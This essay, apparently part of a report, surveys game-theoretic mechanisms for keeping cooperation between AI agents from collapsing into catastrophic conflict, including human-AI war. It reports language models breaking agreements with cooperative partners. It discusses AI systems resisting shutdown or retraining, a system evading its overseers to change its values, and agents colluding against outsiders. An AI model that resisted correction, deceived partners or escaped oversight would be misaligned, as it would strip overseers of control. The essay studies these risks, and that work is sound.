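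A victim can punish provocations in proportion to their size, without waiting for them to reach a limit. If a provocation earns the provoker 1 point and brings a penalty of 1.2, then a step one-tenth as large can bring a penalty of 0.12, which makes small steps as unprofitable for their size as large ones. A victim that detects only half of the provocations needs to double the penalties to keep the average penalty the same. If the victim loses 0.5 points each time it imposes a penalty, it can save up ten small steps and punish them together.

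The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, points out that social norms need sanctions to function, but that an agent able to impose sanctions can also use them to coerce others.

### Risk capital

A limit on acceptable losses can also rise as the other side earns trust. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) borrow the investing idea of risk capital, the money an investor is willing to lose. Their agent keeps a running total of how much it can risk. When it earns more than it could have guaranteed by playing safe, it adds the surplus to the total and becomes more willing to cooperate. When it earns less, the total shrinks and it becomes more cautious.

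Agents were trained to play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 3/4 of a point per round and mutual defection 1/4, so an agent could guarantee itself 25 points by always defecting, while two agents that always cooperated would get 75 each.

| Agent | Points against a defector | Points against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages cooperation, no limit on losses | 9.9 | 55.2 |
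| Risk capital, starting from 0 | 24.8 | 34.1 |
| Risk capital, starting from 1 | 24.6 | 45.4 |

An agent that started with 1 point of risk capital instead of none scored only about 0.2 points less against a defector and 11 points more against a copy of itself. The agent with no limit scored even higher against its copy, but it lost 15 points to the defector.

Roman and colleagues also prove that safety lowers the agent's score mainly in the early rounds. Because the agent can risk each surplus again, its willingness to cooperate can grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 a round in the simplest case. At that rate, an agent willing to risk just 0.01 points at the start can reach full cooperation in about ten rounds, a delay that hardly matters in a long game. The trained agents were much slower, however, and scored well under 75 points against their copies.

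Risk capital works well against ordinary exploitation but protects much less against a catastrophe. It limits the average loss, so a limit of 10 points would still allow a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The limit also grows with the range of possible payoffs. The method measures losses against what the agent can guarantee itself. If the other side can cause a catastrophe whatever the agent does, the agent can guarantee nothing better than the catastrophe, and any smaller loss counts as safe. An agent in that position needs a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe.

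Roman and colleagues acknowledge that, even without a catastrophe, the method lets an opponent push the agent into accepting less than its fair share, as long as the agent gets more than the guaranteed minimum. With the usual payoffs, if an opponent betrays a steady cooperator every second round, the cooperator averages 1.5 points a round. This is still above the guaranteed 1 point, so the cooperator's risk capital keeps growing.

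### Extortion by threats of catastrophe

An agent that will give up almost anything to avoid a catastrophe is an attractive target for threats. If it thinks refusing a demand carries a 5% chance of losing 1,000 points, it should be willing to hand over up to 50. An extortionist can demand 49 and then repeat the demand. After giving in 21 times, the victim has lost more than it would have lost in the catastrophe.

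*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists extortion among the potentially disastrous failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Carrying out a threat harms the target and usually the extortionist too, so both would be better off if the threat were not carried out.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that AI could make threats more believable by helping people commit to a course of action. Ransomware, for example, works better if the victim is sure paying will bring the data back. They add that the same ability can protect potential victims, who could commit in advance to refusing. A state that never negotiates with terrorists may sacrifice some lives now and save more later through its reputation, but that reputation is no help after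 a loss the state can't recover from.

A milder policy is to refuse at random, just often enough to make unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 points, an equal split is fair, and one of them demands 7. If the other accepts with probability slightly below 5/7, the greedy party averages slightly less than the 5 points it could have had by demanding an equal split. The other party still gets 3 points about 71% of the time, whereas always refusing would leave it with nothing.

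The same method can work against a threat of catastrophe if the catastrophe would also hurt the extortionist. Suppose the extortionist demands 50 points, always carries out its threat after a refusal, and loses 1,000 points when it does. If the victim refuses with probability r, the extortionist's expected payoff from making the demand is 50(1 − r) − 1,000r, which is negative once r exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. A victim that refuses 5% of the time therefore removes the incentive to make the demand.

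This depends on the extortionist knowing the policy and believing it. If ten extortionists made the demand anyway, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. And if the extortionist loses nothing by carrying out the threat, the demand remains profitable unless the victim always refuses. Randomized refusal is therefore better suited to unfair bargains than to threats of catastrophe, where a single refusal can be fatal.

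### Opponents who learn that restraint is reliable

The worked example assumed that restraint would bring 10 provocations a year. If opponents learn that the agent never retaliates and provoke it 30 times a year instead, the break-even escalation risk rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

There is evidence that AI agents exploit reliable partners. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models negotiate an unenforced supply contract in words and then carry it out over several rounds. The models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They still broke them when the contracts became easier to fulfill, so difficulty alone does not explain the breaches. Telling the models not to defect, or adding institutional incentives, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

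A restrained agent can't assume that its partners will resemble it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group. With no manager and no communication, Claude always cooperated, DeepSeek did so 64% of the time, Grok 16%, and Qwen never. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with very short matches, OpenAI's cooperative model died out.

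Flexibility in bargaining creates a similar problem. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that want to cooperate but disagree about what is fair. In one of its games, the two players can agree on payoffs of 4 and 1, which gives the highest total, or on 2 each, which is equal. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. An agent that accepts either principle of fairness avoids a breakdown. But if it is the player that could have had 4, and its opponent accepts only equality, it always gets 2. Giving way is the right choice in that encounter, yet it rewards the opponent for being stubborn.

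Restraint can be conditional. Sajja and Zimmermann describe an agent that honors a contract until it sees the other side violate it, then protects itself. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) shows that training can produce similar behavior. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small Qwen model trained with a method called Advantage Alignment earned nearly the full cooperative payoff when playing copies of itself or agents that always cooperate, but it defected against agents that always defect.

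Both of these agents protect themselves by withdrawing cooperation, which is safe in a game where nobody can be eliminated. If withdrawal could start an irreversible conflict, an agent would need a gentler response, such as the reversible penalty. It could also forgive some provocations at random, as generous tit-for-tat players do with errors, so no opponent could be sure of being forgiven.

### When small losses become irreversible

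A victim can also absorb so many losses that it never recovers. Suppose the agent in the worked example starts with reserves of 100 points and earns 5 points a year. If it never retaliates, its reserves shrink by 5 points a year and it is ruined after 20 years. With the reversible penalty, it loses 4.5 points a year, less than it earns, so it can continue indefinitely.

An agent that always retaliates loses only 1 point a year in ordinary losses. If h is 1%, its chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is about 18%, while an agent that never retaliates is certain to be ruined. If ruin is as bad as the catastrophe, always retaliating is the better policy, even though never retaliating looked better on the annual totals of 11 and 10 points. Restraint is much easier to defend when the victim can replace what it loses.

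Hammond and colleagues give the example of Red Lobster, an American restaurant chain that offered unlimited shrimp for a fixed price. Customers adapted to the offer, the chain lost money, and commentators later blamed the promotion for its bankruptcy.

Retaliating in kind can also cause the catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the best models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves, which depleted the resource faster. A fine or a temporary ban would have punished the offender without depleting the resource further.

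A sensible limit therefore depends more on how close the victim is to losing its ability to recover or respond than on how much it has lost. A victim may be able to tolerate losing 10 points of income, but not the missiles or territory it needs to stop the next attack. The limit also has to leave the victim enough time to act before it loses that ability.

### What could cause catastrophic conflict between AI systems?

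Clifton starts from Fearon's explanations of war, which include private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. He finds indivisible stakes the least convincing. If both countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a disputed territory, they can hold a lottery with those odds and avoid the losses of a war. The loser would still have to honor the result, so the commitment problem remains.

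AI could change how serious these problems are. More capable systems could destroy more when bargaining fails. They might also be better at making binding commitments, modeling each other, and modifying themselves or building successors.

One danger is a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one does, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they crash and get −10 each. Driving straight is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver does the same is below 10%. If one driver is known always to swerve, the other does best by driving straight. But if both commit to driving straight by throwing out their steering wheels, they crash.

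Openness may or may not help. A country that watches its rival closely might discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But a commitment is useful only if others can see it, so better monitoring also makes such commitments more attractive.

Hammond and colleagues stress that AI systems can come into conflict even if each one faithfully serves its own user, because the users want different things. They also warn about rigid commitments. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. An AI agent that automatically enforces a fixed limit could make the same kind of mistake. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments.

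In the essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether making AI systems do what their operators intend would be enough to prevent such conflicts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. One essay in the series, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), argues that it would not always be enough. Highly capable systems might fail to avoid a conflict that is bad even for them, or a conflict might be terrible for people but not bad for the systems fighting it.

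Restraint can prevent a conflict that neither side wants, for example by stopping a misunderstanding from escalating. It gives much less protection against a system whose goals the catastrophe would not set back. Such a system loses little by threatening a catastrophe, and randomized refusal would not deter it.

### Whose losses are they?

An AI agent that accepts losses is usually giving up someone else's money, security or time. A person can decide to tolerate a dishonest supplier to avoid conflict, but an AI negotiating for that person needs permission to do the same. Sajja and Zimmermann found that the instructions and incentives that made agents keep their contracts also significantly reduced their earnings, a loss that would have fallen on the people they represented.

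The client may also bear only a small part of a catastrophe. Suppose the client bears 100 of the 1,000 points in the worked example and other people bear the rest. When the escalation risk h is 1%, the client loses an average of 2 points a year if the agent always retaliates and 10 if it never does. But the average loss from always retaliating is 11 points a year when everyone is counted. An agent that considers only its client would therefore retaliate at any escalation risk below 9%, but that threshold drops to 0.9% if the agent counts everyone's losses.

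Neither approach is clearly right for every agent. Someone who hires a lawyer expects loyalty, but within limits on how much it can harm bystanders. One reasonable arrangement would let clients decide how much they are willing to lose in ordinary disputes, while the law or the developer limits the risks an agent may impose on others. The client should know about any restraint built into the agent, even if revealing the exact limit to opponents would invite exploitation. Exploitation is a particular concern for AI because developers can run many copies of the same system, so an opponent that learns how much one copy will tolerate can use that knowledge against the others.

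Compensation could make restraint fairer. When h is 1%, the client gives up 8 points a year by never retaliating, and everyone else avoids an expected loss of 9 points. The others could give the client between 8 and 9 points a year, which would leave both sides better off. Without compensation, clients have a reason to choose a more aggressive agent.

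## What can sustain cooperation when there may be no second chance?

Reciprocity needs another round, a victim who can still punish, and losses that both sides can survive. A conflict that could end the relationship removes some of these conditions, but the parties can sometimes restore them or find a substitute. They can turn one large deal into many small ones or ask an outsider to do the punishing. AI agents that can inspect each other may not need a later round. If conflict still breaks out, an earlier agreement can make it less destructive.

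### Dividing a large stake into small steps

Suppose two rivals each hold an asset worth 60 points to its owner and 100 to the other. Each would gain 40 points from a swap. But if they must hand the assets over at the same moment and will never meet again, each is 60 points better off keeping its own, whatever the other does.

Schelling's remedy was to divide such a deal into parts, so that each side risks little at a time and has later parts to lose. If the rivals swap a tenth of the assets at a time, cheating in the first exchange saves 6 points but gives up nine later exchanges worth 4 points each. But cheating in the last exchange puts no later gains at risk, and cheating in the one before it saves 6 points and risks only 4. If both sides know how many exchanges there will be, each expects cheating at the end and so has reason to cheat earlier, all the way back to the first exchange,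 as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

Making each exchange smaller than the last avoids this. The rivals could swap 40% of the assets, then 24%, then 14.4%, and so on. Each exchange would be 60% as large as the one before, and there would be no final one. If the rivals are patient, the exchanges still to come are always worth as much to them as they would save by cheating. After ten exchanges, less than 1% of the assets remains to be exchanged, which is perhaps too little to fight over.

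Small steps also help when one side doubts the other's honesty. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson analyzes partners who do not know whether the other is honest and who jointly decide how much is at stake as the relationship develops. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and their behavior quickly reveals who is honest. Two honest partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first.

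The stakes must not grow too fast, though. Suppose a dishonest partner cares only about how much it can steal and has a δ of 0.8. If the stakes grow by 10% a round, a theft delayed by one round is worth only 88% as much to the partner, so it cheats at once, while little is at risk. If they grow by 50%, the delayed theft is worth 120% as much, so the partner cooperates until the stakes are high.

Splitting a deal into smaller exchanges does not remove the danger of a disabling attack, because a rival capable of one can strike between any two exchanges. Some stakes are also hard to divide because even a part of them confers power, as Fearon argued about the Golan Heights.

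### Why permanent concessions have to grow slowly

Often neither side can take back a concession it has made. For example, a country that destroys a complex weapon may find it very hard to build another. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two players who choose a level of cooperation in every round and can never lower it. A higher level reduces the payoff of the player who chooses it and raises the other's.

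When cooperation is permanent, players cannot backslide, but they also cannot punish each other in the usual way, by withdrawing cooperation. The only penalty left is to stop increasing it. The players cannot begin with full cooperation, because neither would then have any further increase to withhold. For the same reason, their cooperation can approach its final level but never reach it.

In the simplest version, costs and benefits rise in proportion to cooperation. Suppose each point of benefit to the other side costs a player 0.6 points. On the best path that the players can sustain, their level after t rounds is

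1 − (0.6/δ)ᵗ,

where 1 is full cooperation. With a δ of 0.9, they reach 33% in the first round, 56% in the second and 98% by the tenth. If δ is 0.6 or lower, they cannot cooperate at all.

When a player's sacrifice rises more steeply with the level of cooperation, the players stop short of full cooperation however long they continue. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, cooperating at level c gives the other player c points and takes c²/2 points from the player who cooperates. With a δ of 0.8, the players can start at 0.4 and approach 0.8, but never pass it. Near full cooperation, which is a level of 1, both players gain almost nothing by increasing further, while a player who holds back still avoids nearly the whole sacrifice. More patient players get closer to 1.

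Players can sustain more cooperation if they can reverse a little of it. Being able to cut back makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes punishment harsher, and Lockwood and Thomas find that the harsher punishment has the larger effect. This suggests that an arms treaty might work better if countries could put some weapons back into service after a violation.

The model leaves out the worst danger in disarmament, because a player who has cooperated more than the other can lose points but not be conquered. A country that disarms partway might give up its second-strike capability and invite an attack, so the order of the steps matters as much as their size.

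Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) write in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that "a nuclear war is fought only once," but rivals can change the game before they play it. In the disarmament games they describe, the players take turns giving up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking the next. The steps must be arranged so that neither player ever has a reason to stop. Sometimes no such arrangement exists, and finding out whether one does can be computationally very hard. The prospects improve if players can also give up particular ways of randomizing among their moves. This may be easier for AI, because programmers can commit to code that rules out those ways of randomizing.

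### Bringing in an enforcer

If the victim of a betrayal may not survive to punish it, someone else can. Courts do this for ordinary contracts. Where no court has authority, each side can leave a deposit with an outsider, who keeps it if that side attacks.

A decisive conflict requires a larger deposit. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a betrayal gains 2 points, so a deposit slightly above 2 is enough even if the players never meet again. In the constructed game in which every attack succeeds, the victor earns 4 points a round, and δ is 0.9, an attack is worth 41 points and steady cooperation 30, so the deposit must exceed 11. If the outsider can prove only half of all attacks, the deposit must exceed 22.

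The victor must also be unable to seize the deposit. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, see the same difficulty in a contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other. No ordinary court could enforce it, and after a breach nobody would be left to sue. An enforcer strong enough to overpower both sides could enforce the contract, but could also exploit them. Outside enforcement is therefore most useful when a conflict is final for the parties but not for the enforcer. For instance, a price war can bankrupt a firm but leaves the courts intact.

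### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents may be able to punish a betrayal in the same round in which it happens. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each submit a computer program to choose a move. Before choosing, each program can read the other's code. Game theorists call an equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative one uses this program:

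- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each earns the usual 3 points. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects, and she earns at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, even though they play only once.

Timing matters when a betrayal can eliminate its victim, because an eliminated player cannot retaliate. In the constructed game, an attack disables the other player only if that player is cooperating. A program that detects a planned attack in the other player's code can defect in the same round, so it doesn't have to survive the attack before responding. The attack then fails, and the attacker gets 1 point.

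This equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a single character will defect against each other. A more robust program cooperates outright 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until a simulated program cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

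If a program cooperates outright 1% of the time, a program that always defects earns 5 points against it in those cases and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.04. The chance of cooperating outright can be as high as 1/3, the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat, before some other program gains by defecting occasionally.

Letting players read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation, since it is also an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect. The method also requires that the code on display is the code that runs, and that its owner cannot replace it at the last moment. A rival planning a surprise attack has an incentive to display a harmless program. Governments and other human organizations have no code to show.

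### Recursive joint simulation

Agents could watch copies of themselves play the game instead of reading code. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that simulates both agents playing a prisoner's dilemma and shows them the result before they choose.

A single simulation does not help. After watching it, the agents know that they are in the real game and that no further game follows, so both defect. The simulated agents foresee that cooperating would not change this, so they defect too.

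The solution is to give the simulated agents the same device, so that they also watch a simulation before they choose, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. To end the chain, the device refuses each request with a probability of, say, 1%. The innermost agents then choose without seeing a simulation, the next pair sees their choices, and so on up to the real agents. On average there are 99 simulations for each real game, and no agent can tell whether its own game is real or simulated.

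Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in any of the simulations below it. An agent considering a betrayal has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it gains 2 points. In the other 99% of cases it is a simulation, and its defection leads the real agents to defect, which loses its real counterpart 2 points. The average gain is 0.02 points and the average loss 1.98, so the agent cooperates. In general, if the device refuses with probability p, cooperation is worthwhile when

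2p ≤ 2(1 − p),

or p ≤ 1/2. This is the grim-trigger threshold of the repeated game with 1 − p in place of δ. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games are strategically equivalent.

The simulations thus act as harmless earlier rounds, in which agents can observe and punish an attack before anyone suffers an irreversible loss. This is the closest substitute for a second chance among the mechanisms here, but it depends on two strong assumptions, that agents cannot tell simulation from reality and that they care only about the real outcome. An agent that finds a reliable sign that it is real can attack safely.

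The equivalence also means that the folk theorem's less attractive equilibria are possible here. For example, one agent could insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10, and defect forever if the other resists, so the other might do better to accept.

### Do these mechanisms work with language models?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, using six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. The instructions told each model to maximize its own points. Without the mechanisms, almost all the models defected nearly every time. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated.

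The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them.
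- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

Mediation and contracts can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing independently. A contract could instead require any player who defects to give the other 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating.

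In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | Not measured |
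| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favored models that cooperated with others who did the same. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use, so a group often needed only one good proposal.

The models behind these averages earned very different payoffs. Under contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114% of the full cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. The gap between repetition and mediation is also small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

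Two findings suggest that the models were not simply calculating the value of future rounds. Raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to cooperation under repetition. Under reputation, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

Contracts and mediation have an advantage in irreversible conflicts because they do not depend on later rounds. But Tewolde and colleagues gave the players free, perfect enforcement, and no player could break a contract, deceive the mediator or eliminate another player. The study shows that models can use reliable institutions, including some they design, but it does not show that such institutions would hold when breaking the rules could bring a permanent victory. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents might use the same tools to collude against outsiders.

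### Agreeing on a milder substitute for conflict

If two sides cannot rule out conflict, they may still be able to make it less destructive. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were, and they do not require the agents to agree on what is fair.

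One example is a simulated war. Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over resources worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 30 points. If they fight, each can expect 35 points. They could instead bargain as before, but agree that if the talks fail, they will simulate the war and give all the resources to the simulated winner. Each could then expect 50 points if the talks failed, because nothing would be destroyed.

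Another example is a surrogate goal. Suppose an extortionist might threaten to delete a client's medical records. The client's AI agent could create a successor that cares slightly more about preserving some worthless file than about the records, and would concede just as much to protect it. The extortionist would then gain more by threatening the file. If the talks fail and the extortionist deletes the file, nobody loses anything that matters.

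But a milder substitute may change how the parties bargain. A party that expects 35 points from a real war will accept an offer of 40, but will refuse it if it expects 50 from a simulated war. The other side may therefore reject the arrangement for fear of tougher demands. The agenda's main answer is for each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. The other side must be able to verify this, which requires knowing what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

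The loser of a simulated war must also accept the result. An AI system that loses the simulation but still has an even chance in a real war can expect 35 points from fighting and none from giving in. Without a binding commitment, it still has reason to fight, so the simulation only delays the war.

Binding commitments can also lead to the kind of commitment race Clifton described. Suppose two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same. The successors then demand 120% between them, and neither can back down.

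The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that hasty commitments of this kind could rule out safer arrangements later. Even a sensible precaution might do so. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war kills everyone who could approve, the system can never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, but this would create a new risk, because a system that wanted to change its values would have a reason to lose contact with its overseers.

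### Could people and AI systems avoid a war?

A conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own would involve all of these problems. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining theory to AI systems that can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Because war harms both sides, some settlement should usually be better for both than fighting.

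Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AIs might fail to reach an agreement that avoids war. The first is that they may disagree about who would win, since tests of AI capabilities are a poor measure of military strength and there has been no earlier war between them to learn from. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, each expects to get 56% of them by fighting, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

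Power may also shift quickly as AI systems improve, which gives people a reason to attack early. Some of the most obvious compromises would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger.

Tit-for-tat requires a response that both sides recognize as equivalent to the original act. Human enemies can spare each other's cities and civilians because both have them, but AI systems may have neither. Goldstein argues that without such shared limits, even a war that both sides want to contain could become total.

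His suggestions include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a clear separation between civilian and military AI. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a list of the retaliation each attack would bring, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. More radically, people could give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

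Some of these proposals conflict. A separate territory would give AI systems something to lose and a border to respect, but it would also help them organize, whereas Goldstein elsewhere recommends making AI systems diverse so that they find it hard to act together. The analysis also assumes that neither side is vastly stronger. Goldstein acknowledges that bargaining theory does not apply to a mismatch like the one between people and the ants whose hills they step on.

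### Would legal rights for AI systems help?

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose changing what each side would lose in a war. Under current law, AI systems are property. A company that discovers that an advanced system has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will want to resist. In their model, both sides then face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by permanently disabling the other.

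Threatening AI systems with legal penalties would add little, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down mainly transfers value from people to AI systems, and people cannot credibly promise to honor it as the systems grow more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People might give an AI system computing power in return for a cancer cure, for example. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. A side that destroyed the other would give up the combined value of the many trades still ahead.

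In the constructed game, with the payoffs used above to calculate the deposit, attacking is worth 41 points and peace 30. If trade raises the payoff from peace from 3 points a round to 5, peace is worth 50 and becomes the better choice, even if the victim cannot retaliate. But if the victor could earn 6 points a round alone, attacking would be worth 59, and the same trade would no longer be enough.

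Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to trade even if AI systems become better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or one repair. The AI system gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI system gives the person 5 designs for each repair.

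This argument shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them. An AI system might earn more by taking the land and electricity that people use and running more copies of itself with them. Trade reduced strikes in the arms-race experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang, but the students who took part could not take over their victims' income.

Trade can also shift power. If people give AI systems computing power in exchange for their services, and that makes the systems more capable, each peaceful exchange improves their chances in a later war. People who foresee this may prefer to fight early or refuse to trade. Limits on what AI systems can buy would reduce this danger, but also some of the gains from trade that are supposed to keep the peace.

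Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not solve every problem and describe them as a foundation for further laws, including duties for AI systems. If a system has property and income, a court can impose ordinary penalties by taking these away, without destroying the system. Such penalties would deter small violations much better than an attempt to seize power, since a system that succeeded would no longer be subject to the court.
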